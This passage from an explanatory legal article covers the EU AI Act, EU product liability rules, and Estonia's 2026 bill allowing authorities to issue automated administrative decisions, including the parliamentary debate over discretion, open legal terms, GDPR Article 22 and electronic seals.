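| Continuous human oversight | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign competent people to do so |
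| Record keeping | Technical documentation, and logs that deployers keep for at least six months |
| Supervision and possible sanctions | National authorities, and fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches by companies |

The Act also requires the registration of many high-risk systems, which the outline did not. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that the Act regulates some AI tools in criminal proceedings, a field the ministry had excluded. Military uses remain excluded.

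The Act is narrower in other respects. It applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that checks applicants against fixed conditions for a subsidy would probably fall outside it, even if it wrongly refused many people. The ministry had chosen the term "algorithmic system" to include such programs.

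The Act also defines high risk mostly through a list of uses, whereas the outline treated nearly all profiling by public bodies as high-risk. The list includes AI that authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services. The Unemployment Insurance Fund's model might count as high-risk if it were used to decide who could receive such a service, but might not if it were used only to suggest how often someone should meet a counsellor.

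The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, the rules for providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the duty to disclose chatbots since 2 August 2026. Under the original text, the rules for most high-risk systems, including those used for jobs and public benefits, also applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules until December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer hold. In either case, systems intended for public authorities that are already in use before the high-risk rules apply, such as a profiling model, would generally have until August 2030 to comply.

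### Civil liability after 2020

The ministry left out civil liability because it expected the EU to take up the subject. The European Commission made two proposals on it in September 2022, only one of which became law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against users of AI therefore still depend mainly on national law.

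The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a producer can be liable for a defective program. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Estonia has to change the product liability rules in its Law of Obligations Act. If it misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive against a private producer, although Estonian courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

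The directive would make it much easier for the cyclist in the delivery-robot example to prove a defect. A cyclist with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. If the producer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the cyclist shows that it is likely. In judging safety, the court must consider the robot's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

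The producer can still use the defence for undetectable defects unless national law removes it, but the relevant period now includes the time when the robot remains under the producer's control, for example through software updates. A producer who kept updating the robot while receiving reports of near misses would have trouble using the defence.

The directive does not change the cyclist's claim against the company that operates the robot, which still depends largely on whether an Estonian court considers the robot a source of greater danger.

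## Automated administrative decisions, from sector rules to a general power

One part of the 2020 plan, its clause on automated administrative acts, did eventually lead to legislation. An authority's information system issues these acts without an official's direct involvement. On 17 June 2026 parliament passed a bill on them by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions, according to Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026), the minutes of that week's sittings. The bill amends the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how authorities decide individual cases, and does not address the legal status of AI. The main dispute was over whether one clause could give every authority a general power to automate its decisions, or whether parliament had to give permission separately in each sector's law.

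### What sector laws already allowed

Since 1 January 2019 Estonian law has expressly allowed automated acts by the tax authority and automated decisions on environmental charges. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020) also lists unemployment insurance among the fields in which parliament had authorised automation by 2020. Authorities can also automate the handling of forest notices, which owners file before felling trees.

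The tax rule lets the authority issue acts without an official. The statute does not limit the kinds of decision this covers and leaves the list of such acts to the Finance Ministry. Pilving and Mikiver thought this acceptable because tax law defines its terms rather precisely. Much of the automation is also simple. Land tax notices follow fixed rules and involve no machine learning. For tax refunds, a program can grant the claims that meet set criteria and pass the rest to an official.

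Lawyers disagreed about whether authorities needed express permission to automate decisions. Illimar Pärnamägi, head of the Justice Ministry's public law division, told parliament's constitutional committee on 2 June 2026 that, in the ministry's reading, an authority may be able to automate a decision if the decision has a legal basis and no statute expressly forbids automating it (minutes, Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026). Pilving and Mikiver were stricter. They saw no need for special rules when software only helps to prepare a decision, for example by forecasting pollution before an official rules on an environmental permit. But they thought parliament might have to approve the automation once the official accepts the result without real scrutiny or is no longer involved.

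### A benefit claim from application to challenge

Suppose a benefit requires 12 months of insured work, and a woman who has lost her job applies for it online. An employer failed to report one of her months, so the system finds only 11 in the register and refuses the claim.

This kind of decision suits a computer because the applicant either has 12 months or does not, and nobody has to weigh anything. The weak point is the data, since a program cannot find a month that nobody entered. An official who asked the applicant about her last two jobs would probably have found it. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to look for all the relevant facts on its own initiative and, with some exceptions, to hear the person before deciding.

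The Act requires a refusal to state its factual and legal basis, even when a computer issues it. If the refusal states that the register shows 11 months and the law requires 12, the applicant can see why she was refused. She then normally has 30 days to file a challenge with the authority or go to an administrative court.

Pilving and Mikiver argued that judges should ask whether an automated decision itself is lawful, since a program with biased data or poor calibration may still reach the right result in a given case. A person challenging the decision in court would therefore not have to find a fault in the software. For the same reason, an authority cannot satisfy the court by handing over its code and raw data. The decision is still the authority's own, and it has to justify that decision in terms that a person without computer training can follow.

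### The argument against a general power

Kerikmäe and colleagues proposed a general power in 2019. Pilving and Mikiver warned in 2020 that a power to automate any administrative decision could violate the constitution. Pilving and Mikiver both had some influence on what followed. Pilving chairs the Supreme Court's Administrative Law Chamber, and Mikiver was the official responsible for the 2020 plan.

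Estonia's constitution allows authorities to exercise power only on the basis of law. A program can meet that condition only if someone can turn the law into code or the program can learn it. This is easy for a requirement such as 12 months of insured work. But many statutes use open terms, such as "overriding public interest" or "danger", which an official must interpret before applying. A system trained on past decisions can imitate them, but it may fail in new cases, such as a tax avoidance scheme that legislators did not foresee. Court rulings and social change also alter what the terms mean. Periodic testing helps only partly, because no set of tests covers every situation.

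Pilving and Mikiver added that automated decisions still require interpretation, but it happens earlier, when developers build the system or the system learns from data. The person affected cannot argue about the interpretation at that stage, and the authority may have little say either.

Discretion makes the problem harder. Pilving and Mikiver used the example of an order to close a fish factory infected with a dangerous bacterium. The legal theorist Robert Alexy expresses the weighing of two competing principles as a formula:

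W(i,j) = (I(i) × W(i) × R(i)) / (I(j) × W(j) × R(j))

Here *i* is consumers' health and *j* is the freedom to do business. For each principle, *I* is the seriousness of the harm if the principle is overridden, *W* is its general importance, and *R* is the probability of the harm. The authority should close the factory only if the result is greater than 1.

Suppose that both harms score 4 for seriousness, that contaminated fish has a 50 per cent chance of reaching consumers, and that closure would certainly bankrupt the factory. If health and business count equally, the result is (4 × 1 × 0.5) / (4 × 1 × 1), or 0.5, and the factory stays open. If health counts three times as much, the result is 1.5 and the factory closes. A computer can do the arithmetic, but somebody has to choose the weights, and nobody can work out from past data how much public health ought to matter.

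Pilving and Mikiver concluded that fully delegating a complex discretionary decision to an algorithm would be a gross error. In Estonian law it would count as a failure to exercise discretion, and courts can find a decision unlawful on that ground. They did not object to using an algorithm as an aid.

Two American scholars, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, had suggested that machine learning without a hearing might sometimes be more accurate on average than officials who hold one. Pilving and Mikiver replied that a person within the margin of error is still entitled to a lawful decision. That is true, but officials make errors too. If a program wrongly refused 2 claims in 100 and officials wrongly refused 5, insisting on officials would leave more people with unlawful refusals. It would be better to use the program and give everyone it refuses easy access to an official.

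Pilving and Mikiver themselves proposed something similar for routine decisions that benefit the applicant and harm nobody else. The computer would issue the first decision, and the applicant could ask for a human decision within, for example, a month. Officials would approve decisions of medium complexity after examining the arguments and the facts, and people would still make the hardest ones, such as where to build a railway.

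Part of Pilving and Mikiver's argument is now dated. They thought the technology of 2020 could not take part in a real exchange of arguments or explain a decision in legal terms, but language models can now produce competent legal arguments and answer objections. Their concern about reasons has held up better. They wanted the reasons given for a decision to be the ones that had actually led to it, and a well-written explanation may have little to do with how a system reached its result.

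### The 2020 clause and the first bill

The Estonian Ministry of Justice quoted the article at length in its 2020 plan and largely followed it. Under the plan, an authority could have issued an automated act only if it had no discretion in the matter and the sector's own law permitted automation. But the ministry described the lack of rules on automation as an obstacle to the digital state, so restricting authorities was not its only aim.

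The ministry also asked whether the state may oblige people to deal with a machine. It saw little difficulty with chatbots that answer general questions, provided the answers are correct and polite. It was more worried about chatbots that take statements or objections in an actual case, where the answers have legal consequences. Its example was iBorderCtrl, an EU pilot project in which travellers entering Latvia, Hungary or Greece could volunteer for an interview with a police chatbot that also worked as a lie detector. A border official assessed the results. The ministry asked whether human dignity, which the constitution protects, required that people always be able to speak to a person instead.

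The government later put rules on automated decisions into bill 634, which would have amended the Administrative Procedure Act and related laws. The bill lapsed because parliament's term ended in 2023. The Justice Ministry had to start again and circulated a new draft in October 2025.

### How bill 866 changed

The new bill reached parliament on 7 April 2026 and passed its first reading on 6 May. Pärnamägi told the committee that the ministry had wanted to restrict technology as little as possible while giving people safeguards. But when the cabinet discussed the draft, it limited the main provision, the new § 7¹, so that authorities could not automate decisions involving discretion or open terms unless a sector's law provided for it.

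The opposition party Isamaa wanted to go further and ban automation for both discretion and open terms. Helir-Valdor Seeder, who presented the amendment, accepted that automation would grow but wanted the law to state that people, not machines, make discretionary decisions. The ministry instead proposed keeping the limit for discretion and dropping it for open terms. On 4 June the committee adopted the ministry's wording by 6 votes to 0, with one abstention, and rejected Isamaa's by 6 to 1, according to that day's minutes (Riigikogu põhiseaduskomisjon, 2026).

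| Version | Decisions involving discretion | Decisions that depend on an open term |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 plan | No automation | Only if a sector's law permits it |
| Bill 866 as it entered parliament | Only if a sector's law permits it | Only if a sector's law permits it |
| Isamaa's amendment | No automation | No automation |
| Committee's wording, 4 June 2026 | Only if a sector's law permits it, and in the way it lays down | Allowed under the general power |

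The first limit matters a great deal in practice. Pärnamägi had no statistics but estimated that authorities issue most administrative acts under provisions with discretion or open terms. By that estimate, Isamaa's ban would have prevented most decisions from being automated. Seeder largely accepted this and asked whether the government's version would also remain unused until parliament changed the sector laws. Pärnamägi confirmed that, for discretionary decisions, lawmakers would have to go through those laws one by one.

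The power is therefore general only for decisions that involve no discretion. The ministry understood the old law to let an authority automate anything that no statute forbade, so the bill may be stricter than the old law for discretionary decisions.

### Can a computer exercise discretion?

The ministry argued that some discretion is so standardised that a program can exercise it. It gave the example of interest on late tax payments, where the same situation recurs often and an authority can decide in advance how to treat ordinary cases. When committee member Pipi-Liis Siemann asked for examples, Pärnamägi replied that automation is possible in principle in any field if the responsible authority can find a program that makes properly reasoned choices.

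That goes much further than the tax example supports. Late-payment interest involves sums of money and many similar cases, and mistakes are usually easy to reverse. The fish factory is a single case with high stakes on both sides.

Pilving, who took part in the same hearing for the Supreme Court, now urged parliament to be "moderately bold". He pointed to felling permits, where authorities have already automated some elements of discretion, and said that officials also work from guidelines. He thought that too many restrictions could slow innovation, and that whether people could be heard and put their arguments mattered more than whether a person or a machine decided.

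This differs from the 2020 article mostly in emphasis. Pilving still said that authorities cannot automate everything. In 2020 he and Mikiver had also recognised that officials rely on standard rules, but said that an official must be free to depart from them in an unusual case. An automated system would need a way to detect unusual cases and pass them to a person. A sector law could require this, which is a good reason for parliament to deal with discretionary decisions field by field.

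The committee's chair, Ando Kiviberg, thought as a matter of principle that people should make discretionary decisions, but he voted for the ministry's wording, under which a person must make them until a sector's law provides otherwise.

### The decision to leave out open terms

Pärnamägi's practical reason for dropping the limit on open terms was that it would cause endless disputes about when it applied. He said that the expression "undefined legal term" was itself somewhat undefined, and that almost any word in a statute, even "document", can need interpretation.

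The objection to the drafting is sound, but the change leaves a gap that Pilving and Mikiver's article had identified. Suppose a law obliges an authority to pay a rural subsidy to anyone whose business is "sustainable". The authority has no discretion once an applicant meets the condition, so under the committee's wording a program could decide who is sustainable without any permission in the subsidy law. If the same law provided that the authority "may" pay such applicants, the authority would need that permission. The same hard judgement is required in both cases, but parliament would have to approve its automation only where the law says "may".

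The general duties to hear people and give reasons provide some protection. A refusal that merely repeated that the business was not sustainable would be easy to challenge in court. But many people do not challenge decisions, especially over small sums.

### Reaching a person, and GDPR Article 22

§ 7¹ of the bill gives people in an automated procedure the right to personal contact with someone acting for the authority and the right to be heard. The committee replaced "or" with "and" in two places to make clear that applicants and other parties both have the right to be heard, and that the authority must tell both about it. In the benefit example, the right to be heard would let the applicant mention the missing month before the refusal.

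EU law requires safeguards of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person. A public authority will usually need the last exception. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health data.

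It is uncertain whether one clause for all authorities can meet this test. A sector law can name the decision, the data and the safeguards, so a court can judge whether they suit each other. A general clause has to offer the same protection to someone disputing a small charge and someone losing their only income. The right to reach a person and be heard protects people well in simple decisions, but less well where the applicant cannot tell which fact or assumption counted against them.

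Article 22 can also apply where the Estonian provision may not. § 7¹ covers decisions made without the direct intervention of a person acting for the authority, and an official who approves every recommendation arguably intervenes. But in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An authority should therefore not assume that an official's approval takes a decision outside Article 22. Companies cannot rely on Article 22, because the GDPR protects only natural persons, but they have the rights in the Administrative Procedure Act.

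In *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, its opinion on the draft, the University of Tartu had told the ministry that the bill would significantly affect fundamental rights and that the explanatory memorandum did not cover this in enough detail. The committee that received the bill asked the university for its views again, and also asked the Data Protection Inspectorate, the Chancellor of Justice's office, the association of municipalities and the Supreme Court. Only the Supreme Court replied.

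### The Supreme Court and the electronic seal

The Supreme Court's main remaining request concerned proof that a decision is official. An electronic seal works much like a digital signature, except that a system adds it automatically on behalf of an institution. It shows which authority issued a document and that nobody has altered it since. The draft the ministry circulated for comment required a seal on every automated act, but the ministry later removed the requirement.

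Pilving gave the example of a parent who applies for a kindergarten place and receives a reply that looks like ordinary correspondence. The parent may not realise that it is a final decision and that the period for challenging it has begun. The court's adviser Stefan Vingerfeld said the law did not have to use the word "seal", as long as it clearly set minimum requirements and authorities could not simply send decisions by email.

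The ministry replied that the Administrative Procedure Act already had rules on seals for electronic decisions, so there was no need to repeat them. Pärnamägi also explained that many decisions now exist first as data. A motor vehicle tax decision, for example, appears in the information system with its content, addressee, date and payment deadlines, and takes effect on that basis. The system creates and seals a separate file only when somebody downloads the decision. A duty to seal every automated act would be stricter than the existing law and would cover even favourable decisions that authorities may announce informally. Nobody had assessed in detail what it would cost to change the systems.

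As a compromise, the ministry offered a clause requiring a seal unless the law allows an authority to announce the decision in any form. A seal would help someone who later has to prove that a decision is genuine. It would help the parent in Pilving's example less if the system adds it only on download, because a parent who mistakes the message for ordinary correspondence has no reason to download anything. Labelling the message as a final decision in a plain heading, with the deadline for a challenge beneath it, would probably help more.
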